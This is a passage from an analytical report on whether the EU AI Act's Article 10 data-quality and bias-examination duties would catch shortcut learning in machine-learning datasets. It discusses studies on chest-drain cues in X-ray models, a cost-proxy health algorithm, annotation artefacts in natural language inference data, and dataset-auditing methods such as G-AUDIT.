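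Whether the drains would be a problem under Article 10 depends on the intended purpose. If the provider describes it as "detecting pneumothorax on hospital chest X-rays", the sample is representative and the duty is satisfied. If the purpose is to find untreated cases in an emergency department, a dataset in which 80% of the sick patients have drains is plainly unrepresentative, because most of the sick patients there will have none. A provider could therefore satisfy the duty without fixing the dataset by describing the purpose broadly, while a provider that described it precisely would have grounds to notice the problem.

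People could have known about this cue before training, since every radiologist knows what a chest drain is for. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model might learn to detect the tubes. But nobody could look up how many images showed drains, because the NIH dataset has no drain annotations, as *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) points out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem when a radiologist reviewed the trained model's errors and saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images to measure how the model's performance differed with and without them.

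Newer models still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, and five detected pneumothorax better when drains were present. The gap varies a lot, though. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a new classifier on top of one of those six and found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

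### What a duty to cover rare combinations would add

A duty to cover rare combinations would require enough untreated patients with a collapsed lung, and enough patients with a drain but no collapsed lung, to measure performance on each group. In the made-up sample, only 29 of the 1,000 images contradict the drain rule. On a test set with 200 images of each of the four combinations of drain and collapsed lung, the rule's accuracy would fall from 97.1% to 50%. The hospital would have to search for the rare cases deliberately, because with random sampling it would need about 10,000 X-rays to find 200 untreated cases and about 22,000 to find 200 patients with a drain but no collapsed lung.

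Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, ran this kind of test on 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. Tubes were visible in 74.9% of patients with a collapsed lung on one side and 12.7% of patients without one. One of their algorithms had an overall AUC of 0.726 for these one-sided cases. The AUC rose to 0.856 when only the patients with a collapsed lung had tubes. When only the patients without one had tubes, the algorithm could not distinguish the two groups.

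Including the rare combinations in the training data is less reliable. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on data in which a quarter of the pneumothorax patients had no drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together and 0.23 where they didn't, so it usually scored healthy patients with a drain higher than sick patients without one. The researchers used another network to label the drains and kept only its most confident labels, which may exaggerate the effect. Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without drains brought both AUCs to 0.73, but this requires knowing who has a drain whenever the model is used.

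Compton and colleagues tried removing the correlation from the training data by discarding images until both hospitals had the same rate of disease. In the 47 settings where adding a hospital had hurt the result, discarding images improved it 45 times, but the pooled model then beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of the 47. In the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped, discarding images made the result worse 26 times, probably because less data remained.

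Balancing a dataset also means that it no longer matches the population. A provider who took "representative" to mean "in the same proportions as the population" might even think that Article 10 discourages balancing. Providers are allowed to combine datasets, so the sensible course is to keep one test set that matches the population, for estimating everyday performance, and another that covers the rare combinations.

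Removing the cue altogether makes the data less representative. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUCs above 0.94 from a study that excluded every image with a drain. The models could not learn to rely on drains, but the data did not represent the many intensive-care patients who have them.

The greatest weakness of a coverage duty is that somebody must first name the cue. If the provider considers one cue at a time, twenty suspected cues, each present or absent, give only 80 cells to check against a yes-or-no diagnosis. But the provider also needs to know which images contain each cue. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images with automatic drain labels and found that three labelled "no drain" did show one. Other cues are never recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain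 Analysis* (2026) warns that dividing test data by recorded attributes cannot expose failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image.

To get around this, Rueckel and colleagues had people outline the collapsed area on every positive image used to train their best algorithm, so the algorithm could learn where the collapse was without anyone listing the cues it should ignore. Its AUC was 0.892 for patients with tubes and 0.831 for patients without, compared with 0.767 and 0.601 for the earlier algorithm. Some of the improvement may have come from extra training images from other hospitals, and the tubes still had an effect, especially when the collapsed area was small. But the outlines improved the labels rather than the choice of patients, so a dataset could be perfectly representative without them.

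## Does error-free data prevent shortcuts?

Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". It doesn't define "error", which could cover three different problems.

| Problem | Example | Would an error check find it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | An X-ray labelled "healthy" shows pneumonia | Yes, if someone can establish the right label |
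| Correct label, wrong quantity | A hospital records patients' costs correctly, but the model is supposed to predict illness | Only if the checker asks what the label should measure |
| Pattern among correct labels | Every label is right, but sentences with "not" nearly always have the same one | No, because no single entry is wrong |

### Wrong labels

A provider can look for wrong labels by having a second person label a sample of the data. How much correcting them helps against shortcuts depends on where the mistakes are. Suppose a task has two possible labels and a cue matches the true answer in 90% of examples. If 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, the cue matches the recorded label 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the intended rule matches it 90% of the time. Correcting every label raises these figures to 90% and 100%, which helps slightly by widening the intended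 rule's lead from 8 points to 10. But if the cue always matches the true answer, the cue and the intended rule are tied before and after the correction.

An error check can prevent a shortcut when systematic mistakes create the cue. If staff at one hospital often label healthy patients as having pneumonia, signs of that hospital will predict the label, and correcting the labels will weaken the link. However, the Spanish regulator's guideline suggests an overall error rate, which is the same whether the mistakes are scattered or all come from one hospital. The provider therefore has to break the errors down by source.

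*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between errors that bias a model's outputs and errors that only make them noisier. It criticises the Commission's original proposal, which required data to be error-free and complete without qualification, and calls its data-quality goals unrealistic and incompatible with the statistical concepts behind machine learning. One reason it gives is that nobody can tell whether a dataset is free of errors without a good idea of the truth it is supposed to record.

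The final wording largely answers the objection that the duty is unrealistic, because a provider that checks its labels carefully but misses some errors has not necessarily breached it. It doesn't help establish which labels are correct, however. If two radiologists disagree about an X-ray, more effort may not settle which label is wrong. The qualifier makes little difference to shortcuts, though, because even a dataset with no wrong entries can have the other two problems.

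### A correct label for the wrong quantity

US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score from the algorithm was above the 97th percentile.

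The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Black patients were nevertheless sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if, like this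 one, it isn't given their race. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models in the same way on different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Like the agent that nudged the pinball table, the model did what its training rewarded. The fault was in the target, so strictly speaking this is not a shortcut. But a data duty has a good chance of helping here. If Article 10(2)(d) had applied, the provider would have had to write down an assumption like "we assume that future costs measure health needs".

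That would probably not have been enough by itself. Predicting costs was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they did it. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. A provider could have written down the assumption, cited industry practice and carried on. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), an interview study of fifteen data scientists in education and health care, found that they wanted a target to be simple, predictable, portable and usable with the resources they had, as well as valid. They sometimes swapped one target for another that was easier to predict.

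Testing the assumption requires a separate measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before it goes into use, requires a measure that is not derived from the training label, that a clinician can defend, and that comes from outside the model's data pipeline. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs fails the first condition because cost is the training label, and it would have made this algorithm look fair. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that an algorithm can satisfy criteria for fairness between groups and still predict the wrong quantity.

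The hospital could have done a proper comparison before anyone trained a model, because its records contained costs, diagnoses and race. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, showed that a fairly small sample is enough. Using 1,024 patient records, they estimated how much data a model would need to learn the patterns in each racial group. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was the number of chronic conditions. However, the method needs recorded race and at least one alternative label, and the researchers already knew which label caused the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues originally found the problem by comparing the scores of an algorithm already in use with patients'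 health records.

### Giveaway words in correctly labelled sentences

The clearest examples of patterns among correct labels come from natural language inference. In this task, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the hypothesis as true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral).

The Stanford dataset SNLI, published in 2015, contains about 570,000 such pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The instructions gave the example of a caption about two dogs running through a field. Given that caption, it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors, it might be true that puppies are chasing a stick, and it is definitely false that the pets are sitting on a couch.

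In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done little better than guessing. It was right for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

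The crowd workers had apparently found quick ways to write the required sentences. For contradictions, they often used words like "nobody", "no" and "never". For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a reason. Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for such traces of how people produced the data.

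Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The largest relative gains were on datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses, such as SNLI, where the network reached 69.0% accuracy.

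Checking the labels would not have revealed any of this. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, artefacts don't make any particular example incorrect. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of them. A second annotator would agree with that label, and with thousands of others like it. The requirement for "appropriate statistical properties" fits the problem better, because the fault lies in how words are distributed across labels, but a provider would need to know to check for this.

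Someone could easily have found the giveaway words before training a model for the full task. For each word, Poliak and colleagues calculated the share of hypotheses containing it that had a given label. If 190 of 200 hypotheses containing "nobody" were contradictions, the share would be 95%. The problem was also discovered independently in a student project.

Removing the pattern is harder, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral sentences, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

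### The partial-input test

Training a model on only part of each example has become a standard way to audit a dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

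This test involves training a model, but it is still a dataset audit because the developer discards that model and learns nothing directly about the final one. It also takes little compute, since a simple word-counting classifier was enough for SNLI. Researchers still use it, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). The same idea applies outside language. A provider of a pneumonia model could black out the lungs in its X-rays and measure how well a model still predicts the diagnosis.

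A high score from a model given only part of each example proves that the dataset can be solved, at least partly, in a way its makers did not intend, but a low score does not rule this out. Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of SNLI in which two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, revealed the label only when combined. A model given both sentences can get every answer right from the codes, while a model given only one sentence cannot use them to predict the label.

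They also found real patterns of this sort. A model that saw only SNLI's hypotheses scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. In one example, the premise ended in "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. The word "camera" doesn't contradict a boy crying, but children in photo captions usually smile at the camera, so the noun helps predict the label "contradiction".

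A high score also doesn't prove that a model trained on the full input will use the cue. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 600 examples, from SNLI and a related dataset, that a simple model had got right, most likely because of artefacts. They rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed, but left the sentence with the suspected cue alone. For example, they changed a context about a girl walking an ox through a green field so that she rode it through the Sahara. This made the unchanged sentence, which said she was riding her ox in a desert, true.

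A model that relied only on the cue would have kept its old answer and been wrong every time. The language model RoBERTa, trained on complete examples, was right at least 75% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit. In the eighth, where a neutral pair became an entailment, it was right only 42% of the time. So the model relied on the artefacts at most in part. A provider that fails a partial-input test has good reason to investigate its model, but can't yet conclude that the model has learned a shortcut.

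### Test sets that break the pattern

Researchers have tested whether models use a cue by writing examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models labelled a hypothesis as true whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "the lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "the actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong one for "the doctor was paid by the actor" and "the doctor paid the actor". A test on the hypothesis alone cannot detect this cue, because word overlap depends on both sentences.

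The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It tests whether models rely on word overlap, the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, or on two narrower versions of that rule. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. Four models trained on the MNLI dataset did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the rule was right, but mostly scored below 10% when it was wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Even BERT, one of the best language models of the time, got every pair wrong when the subject and object had changed places. Human experts averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

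Of the 392,702 examples in MNLI's training data, 2,158 supported the overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. A developer could have counted these before training, but only after thinking of the rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. Although the original data had no wrong labels to fix, they had too few examples that contradicted the rule, much as the X-rays included too few untreated collapsed lungs.

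*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studies a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the score of people without training in the task.

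When the researchers removed the claim and the reason, BERT still reached 71% from the two statements alone. Part of the explanation was the word "not", which a model could use to choose between the statements in 64% of all examples. Choosing the statement with "not" was right in 61% of those examples. In the test set alone it was right only 52% of the time, so checking the strongest single word there would have found almost nothing, although combinations of cues were still very useful to a model.

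Niven and Kao then added a copy of every test example with the claim reversed, so that the other statement became the right one. Each word in the statements now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is fair for these models, but they had only 1,210 training examples, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what BERT could have learned from better data.

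### Do large language models still use such cues?

These results are old, and today's language models are far more capable, but they can still use some of the same cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on sentence pairs with all the nouns deleted. This removes much of what a reader needs but leaves words like "not" in place.

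They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. With three labels, guessing scores 33.3%, so a model that falls from 93.3% to 63.3% has kept half of its advantage. On MNLI, the seven models that answer without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70%. On ANLI, whose makers asked people to write examples that fooled strong models, the same seven kept 14% to 29%.

The models might have seen MNLI during their training, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had two other language models write new sentence pairs based on recent Wikipedia text. Volunteers checked the labels. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When they instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which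 removes "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of their advantage on the cue-free pairs. This is good evidence that the cues matter, though only one volunteer checked most of the labels, and the two sets differed in other ways, such as hypothesis length.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on another kind of cue, spurious links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. The paper did not test reasoning models, and it calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because those models' training data are not public.

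With the sentences intact, however, the models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs, only slightly below their 98% to 100% on the MNLI-style pairs. The models can evidently draw the inference without a giveaway word. If a provider builds a system on such a model, giveaway words in the provider's data are therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than they were in 2018, but they are still a good reason to test the system on examples without those words.

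## Would an examination for bias find a shortcut?

Checks for errors and representativeness can miss giveaway words and chest drains, because the labels are right and the samples are typical. Article 10(2)(f) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act separately requires providers to examine the data for possible biases. What they have to look for depends on whether "bias" has a narrow or a broad meaning.

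### Two readings of "bias"

On the narrow reading, the provider only has to compare groups of people, for example by checking how often the women and men in the data have the disease. On the broad reading, a scanner's mark or a surgeon's ink could also count as bias.

The narrow reading has a good deal of support. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions bias in the same sentence as the "persons or groups of persons" on whom providers intend a system to be used. The exception for sensitive data also concerns groups. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu ties the exception to bias detection under points (f) and (g), and *Recital 70* on the same site gives its purpose as protecting people from "the discrimination that might result from the bias in AI systems". *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) describes the same aim in its analysis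 of the exception's earlier version.

But providers would need that exception on the broad reading too, because it covers differences between groups as well as other biases. Point (f) lists three effects and joins them with "or", so a bias that endangers health is covered even if it doesn't lead to discrimination. Point (f) also refers to the health and safety of "persons", whereas paragraph 3 of the same article refers to "persons or groups of persons", so the drafters could have mentioned groups in point (f) if they had wanted providers only to compare them.

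Other official texts slightly favour the broad reading. Deman (2026), in the student working paper *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, cites a 2021 European Commission definition that covers any systematic, recurring computer error with unfair results, and gives favouring one group over others only as an example. Deman argues that the Act regulates bias as a technical concept and leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to other EU laws. However, the paper's technical measures compare groups, for example by checking whether each group receives positive predictions at the same rate.

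The draft European standard on bias (DIN lists a version dated November 2026) may eventually help, but a draft can't settle what the Act means. The broad reading seems somewhat stronger, but a provider that only compared groups could reasonably argue that it had complied.

### What comparing groups can find

Van Bekkum illustrates a group comparison with a fictional system, based on a real Dutch audit, that looks for fraud among students who receive grants. The system uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. None of these seems to reveal ethnic origin. To find out whether they act as proxies for it, the organisation has to collect data on ethnic origin and check whether each factor correlates with it. It also has to check whether the three factors together predict ethnic origin, because factors that don't reveal it separately can reveal it in combination.

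Nobody can list the factors this way for images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in a medical image. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from sources not used in training.

The researchers could not identify what the networks were using to recognise race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. The networks still recognised race after the researchers removed information about bone density, and after they filtered the images until no anatomy was discernible. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. A provider therefore can't crop race out of an X-ray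 as it might crop out a photographer's tag, and a model can still detect race from the image when the patient records omit it.

This doesn't apply equally to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. The networks predicted race less accurately, and those predictions transferred poorly and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

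A network's ability to read race doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses race, and Gichoya and colleagues don't consider the ability itself the important issue. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined how a model's encoding of demographic attributes relates to unequal errors. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the task and the training method. For each model, they measured how well a simple classifier could read age, sex or race from the model's internal representation, and how much the model's error rates differed between groups. When the task was to recognise X-rays with no finding, the relevant error was calling a sick patient healthy.

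On that task, the models that encoded age more strongly also had larger gaps between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82. The equivalent correlation for sex, among models detecting collapsed lungs, was 0.59. This is decent evidence that some of the models used demographic shortcuts, but it doesn't show which ones.

Examining the data here would have raised too many suspicions. Yang and colleagues compared disease rates and images between groups and found statistically significant differences for most of them. In datasets with hundreds of thousands of images, even small differences are statistically significant. A provider that reported every difference would have a long list of possible biases and little idea which ones a model would exploit.

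### Fixes that work at only one hospital

Point (g) of Article 10(2) requires measures against the biases that the provider identifies. Yang and colleagues tested several such measures, including giving more weight to underrepresented groups and training models to discard information about group membership. On held-out X-rays from the training source, some of these closed the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy.

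The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. For 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers compared each model's fairness on Boston data with its fairness on five other datasets pooled together. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the relationship was positive but weak.

Another model was trained on Californian X-rays to recognise those with no finding, then tested on X-rays from Boston. On X-rays from the Californian source, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men. Comparing the sexes in the Californian data would have correctly shown little difference there, but would not have revealed the gap in Boston.

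Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose representations contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original setting. But a provider can only make that choice by inspecting trained models, and it needs to know the patients' attributes. Only two of the six X-ray datasets in the study recorded race.

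### Surgical ink

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with groups of people. Doctors use violet ink to mark the skin before surgery, so ink can appear in close-up photographs of moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tests how the ink affected a classifier already approved as a medical device for the European market. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of which were melanomas, with and without ink, and then cropped the ink out of the images.

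| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the markings. The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, but they did not test this. The cropped images had even fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so something else around the moles may also have misled the classifier.

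Comparing groups could easily miss this problem. Suppose a fifth of benign moles carry ink, in both women and men. With the error rates above, the classifier would wrongly flag 54.2% of the marked moles and 15.9% of the others. The false-alarm rate would be about 23.6% for both sexes (0.2 × 54.2% + 0.8 × 15.9%). If doctors marked older patients' moles more often, a comparison by age would show a difference, but the provider might conclude that the classifier was relying on wrinkles.

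The broad reading of point (f) would probably cover the ink, since a false alarm can lead to unnecessary surgery. Someone could also have found the cue before training by counting how many benign and malignant images showed ink, although with more than 120,000 training images this would have taken a lot of work or a separate ink detector. The researchers found the effect by testing the finished product.

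### Measuring any recorded attribute

A broad examination needs a method that can treat a camera in the same way as a patient's age. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed one called G-AUDIT at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It rests on the idea that a cue is dangerous only if it predicts the label and a model can find it in the input. The procedure has four steps:

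1. List the attributes recorded for each example, such as the patient's age, the hospital and the size of the image.
2. Measure each attribute's "utility", which is how much it reveals about the label.
3. Measure its "detectability", which is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input.
4. Rank the attributes and have experts examine those that score highly on both.

Utility is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. For an attribute A and a label Y, MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the attribute is known and H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes-or-no label that is positive with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome.

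In the made-up hospital with chest drains, 100 of the 1,000 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so p is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. Among the 89 images with a drain, 80 showed a collapsed lung, which again gives about 0.47 bits. Among the 911 without one, 20 did, which gives 0.15 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.089 × 0.47 + 0.911 × 0.15, or about 0.18 bits.

Knowing whether there is a drain thus provides about 0.29 of the 0.47 bits. By the same calculation, the hypothetical rule that looks at the lungs would provide only about 0.20 bits. The drain is more informative, even though it is useless for finding untreated patients.

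Detectability takes more work to measure because auditors have to train networks. They split the data into parts, train a network on all but one, and use it to predict the attribute for the held-out part. They repeat this until every example has a prediction, then calculate the mutual information between the predicted and actual attributes. Like a partial-input test, this is still a dataset audit.

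The disease itself can reveal an attribute. If melanoma patients are mostly old, for instance, a network could predict that a patient is old by recognising the melanoma. In such cases, Drenkow and colleagues train one network on malignant images and another on benign ones, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

### An audit of skin images

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public skin-lesion image dataset, after excluding images with missing attributes. The task was to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. They adjusted the utility scores for chance, so the figures below are not directly comparable with the bits in the drain example.

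| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores were the year and the image's original height and width, none of which describes the patient. They don't cause cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The networks could still recognise the original height and width after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. A provider that compared patients only by age, sex and skin colour would have missed all three.

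The utilities look small, so the researchers estimated how much damage a cue of that strength could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, made it agree with the diagnosis to a chosen degree, and trained a classifier on the result. They then tested the classifier on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and the correlation was completely reversed, but it shows that a provider shouldn't dismiss a weak cue.

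A low utility doesn't rule out bias either. The score of zero for skin colour means that skin colour gave no information about whether a lesion was malignant. A classifier can still perform badly on dark skin simply because its training data had too few examples of it. A broad audit for shortcuts therefore can't replace comparing performance across groups.

The two kinds of bias can also overlap. In another audit, Drenkow and colleagues examined a dataset for detecting stigmatising language in medical records. For two of its three tasks, the clinical department had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were all female, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black. A model that relied on signs of the department could therefore treat groups differently without using race or sex directly. Comparing its results by race or sex might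 reveal the difference, but would suggest the wrong cause.

### Shortcut detectives

Hospital records usually have no column for an attribute such as image sharpness. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found a way to test for it in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They randomly divided 46,894 chest X-rays with no finding into two halves, altered the sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since neither half contained disease, the network could only succeed by learning to recognise differences in sharpness. They trained another network in the same way for contrast.

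Before using these "shortcut detectives" on other datasets, the researchers gave them two tests using COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. These images should contain no such shortcut, because the positive and negative ones came from the same hospitals and the same period. A detective should therefore do no better than guessing at separating the two classes. When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, a detective should separate them almost perfectly. The detectives scored between 0.47 and 0.56 without the added shortcut and separated the classes perfectly with it.

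The researchers then ran the detectives on COVIDx, a public collection of nearly 30,000 images that computer scientists put together early in the pandemic. Although neither detective had been trained to recognize COVID-19, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, the detectives scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

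To see how this affected diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data. The table gives each model's AUCs on internal tests and on the three other datasets, from the University of Wisconsin, the Valencia region and MIDRC, a collection from several US institutions.

| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
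| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect internal score was hardly better than guessing elsewhere, while the model with the mediocre score kept its score. Collecting both classes at the same hospitals during the same period has a great advantage over searching for cues one by one, because it removes many at once, including some that nobody has thought of. Article 10 doesn't require collecting data this way, but a provider could reasonably choose to do so in response to an examination for bias.

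The comparison doesn't prove that sharpness and contrast caused the COVIDx model's failure, because the two datasets differed in other ways. The model probably used other cues as well, since its internal score was 1.00 and the detectives reached only 0.84 and 0.81.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same detectives to compare 943 convincing artificial chest X-rays with 1,000 real ones. The contrast detective scored 0.05, which means it separated the two sets almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Article 4a gives providers a reason to try synthetic data before sensitive data. But if a provider has too few sick patients from some group and makes up the shortage by adding synthetic images mainly to one class, it may reduce one bias and create a new shortcut.

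### Cues that nobody recorded or suspected

G-AUDIT can only rank the attributes it is given. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have detected known shortcuts such as chest drains automatically and before training. That is true only if someone has recorded which images show a drain, and the NIH dataset does not include this information. Their own audit of skin images covered seven attributes but not surgical ink, so it could not have flagged ink as a shortcut.

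Even basic records are often incomplete. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, examined X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. The field they checked for the direction of the X-ray beam contained it for only 56.5% of the images. In 2.9% of those cases, relying on the field would have led them to label a side view as a frontal one.

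A provider can train networks to fill in missing attributes, but these networks can learn shortcuts too. When Selby and colleagues trained a network to recognise frontal X-rays, its accuracy fell on images with the text removed, apparently because it had relied on the annotations. Networks they trained on images without text did well on images with and without it.

Automatic checks are also best at finding flaws their designers had in mind. The pipeline's quality score detected only 34% of poor-quality images in a test on external data, mainly because it missed scratches and missing pixels. It detected all the poor-quality images without those flaws, including blurred and low-contrast ones. The researchers chose their list of potential shortcuts from published research and their own expertise, and they conclude that radiologists must remain part of the process.

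Zhang and colleagues also state that sharpness and contrast are not the only possible shortcuts in chest X-rays. Their method can be extended to others, but only ones that someone suspects and can artificially add to an image. A dataset that passes both tests may still contain differences in how staff positioned the patients.

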